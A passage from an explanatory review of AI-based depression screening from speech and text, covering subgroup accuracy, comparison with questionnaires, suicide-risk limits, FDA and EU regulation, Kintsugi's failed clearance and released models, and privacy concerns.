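| Mazur and colleagues | Men | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Bauer and colleagues | Women | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Bauer and colleagues | Men | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Weber and colleagues | Women | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Weber and colleagues | Men | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Mazur and colleagues | Under 60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mazur and colleagues | 60 and over | 0.63 | 0.87 |
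| Bauer and colleagues | 18–29 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Bauer and colleagues | 30–59 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Bauer and colleagues | 60 and over | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The differences vary by model. Two of the models miss more depressed men, and the third misses almost all the depressed women. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) also found that a speech model with an overall accuracy of 82% on the extended DAIC-WOZ interviews performed better for young and middle-aged men. Kintsugi's tool missed more cases among people over 60 than among younger people, while the German model flagged too many people over 60. A clinic therefore has to check the particular tool rather than assume that one group is always at a disadvantage.

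Separate thresholds for men and women could help with the German model, as with Kintsugi's, because it separates cases from non-cases about equally well in both sexes. They would not fix the model of Weber and colleagues, which has an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.57 for women, because it barely ranks depressed women above women without depression. The test set had only 14 depressed people, but a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in 200 such tests.

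Karlin and colleagues found little difference between the sexes, with an average error of 4.0 points for women and 4.3 for men. Unlike Kintsugi's tool, their model did well on older people, with a CCC of 0.61 for those aged 65 or over and 0.47 for those aged 40 to 64. Agreement was worst among members from the most socially vulnerable areas, with a CCC of 0.44 compared with 0.61 in the least vulnerable areas. The most vulnerable group contained just 51 people, but the development data had a similar gap (0.46 against 0.61), which makes chance a less likely explanation.

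The paper also lists an AUC of 0.81 for every subgroup in the final test. Groups of such different sizes are unlikely to all have the same AUC, so these figures are not good evidence that the model is equally accurate for everyone.

Even if a tool had the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, a positive result would be more likely to be correct in groups where depression is more common. For example, if sensitivity and specificity were 0.80 in both sexes, and 12% of women and 6% of men were depressed, the PPV would be 35% for women and 20% for men.

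### Race and the language of depression

The clearest evidence of a racial difference comes from written language. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from 868 Americans, half Black and half white, matched for age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but those with more severe depression used them no more often than the rest. Five topics, including self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were likewise related to depression only in white participants.

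Rai and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores for people not in the training data.

| Training data | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A model trained only on Black participants' posts did no better on Black participants than the other model, and it worked better on white participants. The usual remedy for this kind of gap is to collect more training data from the group on which a model performs badly. That might still help, since each group had only about 430 people, but Black participants' posts may contain less of the signal.

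De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the result may reflect how people use Facebook more than how Black Americans express depression. Posts are public, and people who face prejudice may have more reason to keep their distress for private conversations. Posts also give little context, and newer language models might interpret them better than the older ones in the study. These are reasonable objections to a general claim about language, and Rai and colleagues also call for research on speech, but the objections do not make a model that fails on Black users' posts any safer to use on them.

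Kintsugi's tool, which analyses spoken answers, shows no such gap. Its sensitivity was 0.72 for Black participants and 0.71 for white participants, and its specificity was 0.76 and 0.73 respectively. Sensitivity was highest for Hispanic participants (0.80) and lowest for Asian and Pacific Islander participants (0.67), but specificity varied in the opposite direction, so the tool separated cases from non-cases similarly well across groups. These results are encouraging, but the estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise and the participants were volunteers from social media. Karlin and colleagues had no data on race.

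### Language, accent, illness and medication

Markers of depression in one language may not exist in another. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and severity in Korean patients. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear, which could explain the result, but so could the fact that all the patients had bipolar disorder.

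Voice features may transfer better between some languages. *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* reports that one set worked in both Vietnamese and Japanese speakers, with an AUC of 0.98 for more severe depression. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. That AUC is far above most results for speech, so it needs confirmation on recordings from other sources.

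Accents could cause errors in the transcript that a depression model receives. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on emotion recognition, summarises evidence that speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects, with children's and older people's voices, and with speech disorders. None of the screening studies discussed here reports error rates by accent.

Other illnesses can also make screening less accurate. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) found that speech models were worse at detecting depression in people with cognitive impairment. Mazur and colleagues did not ask about other conditions, so nobody knows how Kintsugi's tool performs in people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease or chronic lung disease. Such conditions are common in primary care, particularly among older patients.

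None of these studies reports separate error rates for patients taking sedatives or antidepressants. This is an even larger gap, because these drugs may affect speech directly and many patients in follow-up care take them.

### Why not use a questionnaire?

The main objection to automated screening is that a questionnaire works better. The PHQ-9 is free, takes a few minutes, and has been compared with clinical interviews in tens of thousands of people. Most of these models are also trained to predict its results.

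Bauer and colleagues made the most direct comparison, checking their speech model and three depression scales against the same clinical interviews. The speech model had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.62, compared with 0.66 and 0.80 for the PHQ-9. Among 100 former patients, 30 of whom have relapsed, the speech model would miss 9 relapses and the PHQ-9 would miss 10, but the speech model would raise about 27 false alarms, compared with 14 for the PHQ-9. (Bauer and colleagues give 21 for the speech model, which does not match their published specificity.) Adding speech to the PHQ-9 answers did not improve balanced accuracy, which stayed at 0.73.

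None of the four systems in the first table meets the standard that Bauer and colleagues cite for finding cases, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70. Wiley and colleagues set a higher standard of 0.85 on both measures, matching the PHQ-9.

A clinic could use a model to decide who gets the questionnaire. If it gave the PHQ-9 only to the 149 people whom SIGMA flagged, it would avoid 851 questionnaires but miss 41 cases. Bauer and colleagues allow five minutes for giving and interpreting each questionnaire, so the clinic would save about 71 hours. That saving doesn't seem to justify the missed cases, since patients can fill in the form by themselves in a waiting room.

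The best of supporters' three main replies is that automated screening could reach people who never get a questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that screening takes place in fewer than 4% of primary care visits in the United States. A tool that finds 60% of cases among all patients would find more cases than a questionnaire that finds 85% among the few who receive it. Kiuchi and colleagues have this use in mind, with software analysing a conversation that is happening anyway.

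The advantage depends on why clinics don't ask. Automation could help if staff lack time, but it would only lengthen the queue if they have nowhere to refer the people they identify. The US recommendation for universal screening applies where adequate follow-up is available. Evidence from ordinary medical conversations is also limited. Karlin and colleagues' test set included 110 calls with case managers who did not specialise in mental health, and the CCC was 0.46 on these calls, compared with 0.55 on the mental-health calls.

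A model's estimate may also differ from a questionnaire score because some people understate their symptoms on the form. Karlin and colleagues looked at 42 calls in which the model's estimate and the PHQ-8 score differed by at least two severity bands. Therapists listened to these calls with the questionnaire section removed and rated the member's depression. Their ratings agreed with the model twice as often as with the PHQ-8 score.

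This is weaker support than it seems, because the therapists heard the same conversation that the model had analysed. Neither had access to the questionnaire answers, so they could easily make the same mistakes. For example, both could miss depression in someone who sounded cheerful but reported symptoms honestly on the questionnaire. The therapists did not conduct diagnostic interviews, and they counted as agreeing if they were within one severity category. The study's researchers worked for the insurer and for Ellipsis Health, which developed the model. A convincing test would use full clinical interviews with people whose model and questionnaire scores disagree, including some whom the model rates as healthy but whose questionnaire answers indicate depression.

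The third reply is that patients tire of repeated questionnaires. Bauer and colleagues cite dropout of up to 30% at follow-up and report that fewer than 20% of practitioners monitor symptoms systematically. Analyzing speech from routine phone calls would require no extra effort from patients.

But repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the errors were independent, four tests with the speech model (specificity 0.62) would give a well patient an 85% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 59% for the PHQ-9. The same person's errors tend to repeat, so the true figures are probably lower. Comparing each recording with the patient's own earlier ones might help, but the models that Emden's group trained on weekly voice diaries were barely better than chance at detecting when someone had got worse.

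Questionnaires also take time to administer. Karlin and colleagues found that reading the PHQ-9 aloud took up nearly 20% of call time. An automated tool that was almost as accurate could free that time for discussing treatment. On present evidence, the case for automated screening is strongest where people would otherwise probably not be screened, and weak where they are willing to fill in a form.

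### Do patients benefit?

The studies discussed here measure how well automated screening agrees with a questionnaire or a diagnosis. None tested whether it leads to more treatment or better recovery. Mazur and colleagues say further research is needed to measure how effective their technology is in clinical use. Bauer and colleagues used recordings from a randomised trial, but that trial tested a web-based treatment, not the speech model.

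An accurate screen may still help few people if the later steps fail. Suppose, with percentages invented for illustration, that 70% of the 59 people SIGMA finds attend an assessment, 70% of those start treatment, and one in five of those recovers who would not have recovered otherwise. Screening 1,000 people would then produce about six extra recoveries. Whatever the real percentages, each step can only reduce the number of people helped. Some of the 59 would also have found help without the screen.

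A trial could randomly assign clinics to usual care, a routine questionnaire or automated screening, with the same follow-up for anyone who screens positive. Researchers who do not know each clinic's group would measure how many people start treatment and how depressed they are six months later. Without the questionnaire group, the trial could show that screening helps but not how software compares with a questionnaire. The trial should also count unnecessary assessments and treatments, which may harm people who were never depressed.

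### Suicide risk and false reassurance

The PHQ-8 omits the ninth PHQ-9 item, which asks about suicidal thoughts, so its scores give models no direct information about them. Karlin and colleagues used the PHQ-8 because they could not follow up on answers to that item in old recordings. Wiley and colleagues omitted the suicide question from both of their scales and excluded anyone with current suicidal thoughts. They write that a deployed system would need a separate way to manage suicide risk.

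Man and colleagues trained models to detect suicidal thoughts from the video diaries of their 99 patients. The best of ten models had an AUC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.89), a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.80. It correctly flagged 29 of the 38 patients with suicidal thoughts, missed 9 and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 61.

Those figures probably overstate how well the recordings alone can identify suicidal thoughts. The models also received questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and difficulty describing feelings, and the patients with suicidal thoughts had much higher depression scores (11.6 compared with 7.0). Man and colleagues chose the best model using the same 99 people and have not tested it elsewhere. Their broad definition of suicidal thoughts included feeling that life is not worth living, so the model does not identify who is likely to attempt suicide.

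In a less severely ill group, a much larger share of the model's flags would be false alarms, even at the same accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 people had suicidal thoughts, the model would find 38, miss 12 and wrongly flag 190. Five out of six people flagged would not have such thoughts.

Missed cases are the greater danger, because a clinician who sees a low score may decide not to ask about symptoms. A negative result from SIGMA would lower the chance that a person is a case from 10% to about 5%, and one from the leakage-free model only to 9%. Reporting that "95% of negative results are correct" makes SIGMA sound safer than it is, since 90% would be correct if the clinic cleared everyone without a test.

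The models also have the least data on severe depression. SIGMA's test set had only two people with scores of 20 or more. The insurer's model had 64 severe cases in its test set and still tended to underestimate their severity. A clinic using such a tool should therefore ask directly about suicidal thoughts whenever there is reason for concern, even if the score is low.

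## Regulation, privacy and use in practice

In the United States, whether screening software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. According to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition is a device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not. Most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA does not review. A depression screen doesn't qualify as a wellness product because the FDA's January 2026 wellness guidance excludes products meant for screening or diagnosis, according to Bornstein and Lopez's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026).

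### The De Novo route

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the law automatically puts the product in class III, the highest-risk class. The maker can then file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move it to class I or II, and must show that a set of requirements, called controls, would make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later products of the same type can use the device as their comparison in a 510(k) (FDA, 2026), so the first company bears most of the cost of opening the route for its competitors.

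The evidence required depends on what the maker claims. In *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), an FDA official lists possible controls for mental-health diagnostics, including software validation, clinical testing, a risk-management plan and monitoring after launch. The maker of a tool that aids diagnosis needs a suitable clinical reference standard and an account of how clinicians would combine the result with other information. The maker of a tool that tracks symptoms may need data collected over time to show that the tool detects meaningful changes. The models that Emden and colleagues trained on voice diaries would not meet this requirement.

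### Kintsugi's pivotal study

Kintsugi had tested its voice tool in a large published study, but only against self-reported PHQ-9 scores. For its De Novo request, it planned a pivotal study comparing the tool with clinical interviews. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a plan to enroll up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States and have clinicians interview them using the SCID-5, a semi-structured guide to diagnosis. BiotechHunter's copy gives a start date of March 2025 and a planned completion date of November 2025. Kintsugi has not published results from the pivotal study.

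This was a better reference standard than a questionnaire, but the study would have left important gaps. It covered only depression, although Kintsugi promoted the tool for anxiety too. The study excluded heavy smokers and people with voice disorders, a history of stroke or dementia, or neurological disease that affected their speech. Many primary care patients fall into at least one of these groups. Participants also had to report some disruption to their daily lives, so depression was probably more common among them than among ordinary primary care patients.

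Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder, described the study at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025. Her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, give 75% as the lower bound for sensitivity and specificity. She argued that even a perfect model could do no better than about 75% because the interview is unreliable, and cited a kappa of 0.28. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

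The argument can be checked with a simple calculation. Suppose half the people interviewed are depressed, and each clinician is right with probability a, making errors independently of the other. Then:

kappa = (2a − 1)²

A kappa of 0.28, the value for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, gives a = 0.76, so a model that was always correct would match a clinician's diagnosis about 76% of the time, which is close to Chang's figure. But clinicians in those trials interviewed patients in their usual way, and clinicians using an interview guide like the SCID-5 generally agree more often. At a kappa of 0.70, the same formula gives 92%, which would leave much more room for improvement.

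Chang also proposed letting the tool give no definite result for 35% of people, who would fill in a questionnaire instead. Because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include depression screening, she described results for the other 65% as a 15-fold improvement. That comparison assumes every practice uses the tool, and it counts incorrect results as well as correct ones.

### Did Kintsugi apply?

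Sources conflict on how far Kintsugi got in seeking FDA De Novo clearance. An industry directory lists its De Novo as "pending", which suggests that the FDA was already reviewing an application. In its closure statement, Kintsugi writes that it "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could mistake for success. Hart (2026) reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that the company failed to secure clearance in time, which could be read as a refusal.

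The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes Kintsugi's De Novo submission as "upcoming" on 6 November 2025. By then, Kintsugi had completed four pre-submissions, in which a company gets the agency's advice before applying. Chang's slides date them from 2022 to 2025 and list a one-hour meeting for each. The topics included the choice of reference standard, the accuracy required and, in 2025, the design of studies of clinical usefulness.

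Kintsugi had closed by mid-February 2026. Hart reports that it ran out of money while waiting for its final submission, and Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that it never filed. Kintsugi therefore most likely never completed an application, which would mean the FDA neither granted nor refused one.

According to Nico in *4 Years in Limbo*, the company had spent more than $16 million on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Chang blamed slow regulation, and Hart adds that federal government shutdowns caused further delay. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, also considers the cost of evidence before launch too high. It proposes a smaller study before authorisation and more monitoring afterwards. But authorisation would not have guaranteed the company's survival. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised digital treatments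 and went bankrupt in 2023 because insurers wanted evidence of results in ordinary care.

At the FDA meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that De Novo requests for AI mental-health tools should require randomised trials. The meeting was about generative AI and Kintsugi's tool is not generative, but her point also applies to screening. The pivotal study would have measured agreement with a diagnosis, not whether patients recovered. Kintsugi's evidence of benefit was a case study from one behavioural-health company, which reported a 19-fold return on investment and about half as many patients dropping out. Chang presented no comparison group, so other changes at the clinic could explain the improvement.

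### The released models

Kintsugi published its models when it closed. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, by its former machine-learning team, describes how the team developed them. They trained the models on speech from 23,743 people, who talked about subjects such as a favourite holiday or sport, and tested them on 5,353 others. The table gives the sensitivity of several versions at the threshold where sensitivity equals specificity.

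| Version | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only, first version | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Transcript only | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| Sound only, trained to score the same voice consistently | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Sound and transcript | 70.0% | 69.9% |

The best version reached about 71% accuracy for both depression and anxiety. Each figure is an average over several cut-offs (10 and 15 on the PHQ-9, and 5, 10 and 15 on the GAD-7), not the accuracy at the usual cut-off of 10.

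The third version improved because the developers penalised it for giving different scores to two clips of the same person. The clips came from the same few minutes, so the person's true score could not have changed between them. This penalty may make the model less sensitive to irrelevant variation within a recording, but it does not ensure that the model would detect a change in the same person months later.

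Transcripts predicted depression about as well as sound did, even though no one had asked the speakers about their mood. This casts doubt on Kintsugi's claim that its released model uses only the acoustic properties of speech. The model receives no transcript, but it is built on Whisper, a speech recognition network, and the team trained one of its later sound-only models to imitate a system that included the transcript model. The released model may therefore have learned to respond to words.

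The model's documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, describes it as "clinical-grade" but warns against using it for diagnosis without clinical oversight. It also limits the model to recordings of a single person speaking English, whereas Chang had told the FDA that Kintsugi's technology was "language-agnostic". The model's coarse output labels turn a predicted PHQ-9 score of 9 into "no depression" and one of 15 into "severe depression", although the customary bands for these scores are mild and moderately severe.

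In *Update README.md*, a later edit to the documentation, grehce clarifies that the peer-reviewed study tested a predecessor of the released model. A developer also later acknowledged, in *How to un-normalized unquantized predictions*, that exact questionnaire totals are hard to predict from a 30-second clip and that people with similar totals get overlapping scores. The most discouraging independent result is from Wiley and colleagues, who found that the model did no better than chance against the PHQ-8 in pregnant women.

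Another company could build on the release, but it would still need its own evidence. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect.

### Tools on sale

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, according to its executive summary. None of the authorised products that Gupta lists screens for depression or anxiety. The summary's claim that none of the devices is for mental health is slightly too broad, because it includes autism among mental illnesses and the FDA has authorised Canvas Dx, which uses machine learning to help diagnose autism in children. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports two De Novo authorisations for AI devices from April to June 2026, one for neurological classification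 and one for assessing burns.

Such tools have reached clinics without authorisation. Healthie, a software platform for health practices, offered Kintsugi's tool to customers on three of its plans. Videra Health sells screening based on video answers, and Ellipsis Health developed the model that Karlin and colleagues tested on an insurer's calls. If the FDA's summary is right, neither Videra's nor Ellipsis's screening model had authorisation in November 2025.

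In *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues at the British company Thymia describe a model that predicts individual symptoms from voice and speech. They used data from over 30,000 people, but write that tools for combining such signals have yet to reach the clinic. Limbic, also British, uses a text chatbot to assess patients before they see a therapist. The chatbot obtained UK certification as a class IIa medical device in 2023, and Limbic's chief executive told Axios that it was the only mental-health chatbot allowed "some level of clinical responsibility" (*New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions*, 2023). The certification is not evidence that voice or video screening works, because it covers a text chatbot.

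### How ready the research is

*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (September, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic assessment of voice screening. This scoping review covers 37 separate evaluations from 34 studies and has stricter entry rules than most reviews. The reference standard had to involve a clinician, which ruled out DAIC-WOZ, and no one could appear in both the training and test data. The reviewers excluded 32 evaluations that broke the second rule, as well as systems that combine voice with other modalities.

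| Indicator | Evaluations, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| At least 100 participants | 24 |
| Some explanation of the model's predictions | 16 |
| Recordings and assessments collected prospectively | 14 |
| External validation | 12 |
| Testing in a real clinical or community setting | 3 |

Muntean-Codrea and colleagues rated clinical readiness as low in 9 evaluations, moderate in 24 and high in 4. No evaluation met all five indicators. The top standard for sample size was more than 1,000 participants.

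Even these ratings are generous. Half of the 24 "moderate" evaluations were rated that highly only because they included at least 100 people. A "high" rating requires external validation and one other strength, such as prospective data collection, so a model can receive it without being tested in ordinary care. The model's accuracy does not affect the ratings.

The median AUC was 0.86 among studies that reported one, but Muntean-Codrea and colleagues warn that small, unbalanced samples inflate such figures. Chinese recordings account for 62% of the evaluations, and only one evaluation concerned anxiety, so the review offers little guidance on most other languages or on anxiety screening.

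### European rules

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as the voice or face, so it does not cover systems that analyse only written text. Data-protection law still applies to those systems.

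The guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly, as covering therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and list detecting burnout or depression at work or school as an example of a use that remains banned. A company therefore could not avoid the ban by arguing that depression is an illness rather than an emotion, or that looking for it at work is a medical use. Under this interpretation, a hospital could use a certified tool with its patients but not to monitor its nurses.

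Outside work and education, the EU's AI Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and the organisation using it has to tell the people concerned. Clinical tools also come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. That assessment requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act, which sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

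The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules on emotion recognition and August 2027 for those on medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The proposal did not delay the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education.

### Scoring people without their knowledge

Removing someone's name from a recording does not make it anonymous, because their voice or face can still identify them. Embeddings, the numbers a model extracts from the recording, can also identify them, since some of the speech models that Yeh and colleagues tested were good at recognising speakers. Companies therefore need to protect embeddings as carefully as recordings.

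Software can also screen recorded conversations for depression. In the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the transcript of the November meeting, Chang described a tool that runs in the background of telehealth visits and call-centre calls and is "invisible to the patient". She presented this as a convenience. At the same meeting, Gupta said the FDA considers whether patients know how a device works and what information it uses, giving voice and facial analysis as examples.

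Organisations can also score old recordings. Before one provider network adopted Kintsugi's tool, Kintsugi ran it on more than 16,000 recordings from clinical call centres and received the patients' ages, races, veteran status, past PHQ-9 scores and diagnoses. The aim was to find undetected depression, which could help patients, but the same process would work on recordings made for any other purpose.

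Training data raise a similar problem. Kintsugi drew early training data from its voice-journalling app, which had over 200,000 downloads and which people used to relieve stress. People who stored private journals there may not have agreed to their use in building a commercial screening product.

Employers might use the scores to reject applicants, and insurers might use them to charge more. Chang told Hart that the organisations most tempted to misuse the technology face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse is a more realistic risk than misuse.

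The technical barriers to using these tools are low. Kintsugi's licence allows commercial use, and *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights* offers a version for phones and similar devices that is about a quarter of the size of an earlier conversion. In a test on 20 recordings, it gave the same severity ratings as the original every time. Legal barriers are higher. American disability law, for example, restricts medical examinations by employers. But the main US health-privacy law does not cover most apps or employers, and people can hardly complain about a test they don't know has taken place, even though they could lose a job because of an inaccurate score.

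### Consent, retention limits and human review

Asking for specific consent keeps screening from being secret, but it can't make a poor model accurate. Patients who are told that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" don't learn that software will estimate whether they are depressed. A better request would explain what the tool analyses, who will see the score and what happens after a positive result, and would let people refuse without losing care. Consent means much less when a job or an insurance policy depends on it, because people can't refuse freely.

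When a person withdraws consent, a company can delete their recording, but this does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. If the company has released the model publicly, it cannot recall every copy.

Retention limits reduce the damage from a data breach and prevent anyone from rescoring old calls for a new purpose. They have to cover transcripts, embeddings and scores as well as audio to be effective. Kintsugi kept its research recordings private but published questionnaire totals, demographic details and model scores for the validation and test recordings. Such details can sometimes help identify people even without names. However, deleting audio can hurt a patient who disputes a score and needs the recording to show that the software was wrong. One compromise is to keep the audio for a short, fixed period in which patients can challenge the result.

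Processing the recording on the patient's phone would avoid sending the audio to a company. The small version of Kintsugi's model makes this possible, but it also makes it easier for anyone else with a phone to score people's speech without their knowledge.

Human review can correct a false alarm if the reviewer talks to the patient and is free to disregard the score. A reviewer who sees only "severe depression" on a screen can do little more than approve it. Review also usually starts with flagged patients, so it does nothing for those the software has missed. A clinic can find some of them by giving a questionnaire to a random sample of unflagged patients, which would also show whether the tool's accuracy is changing.
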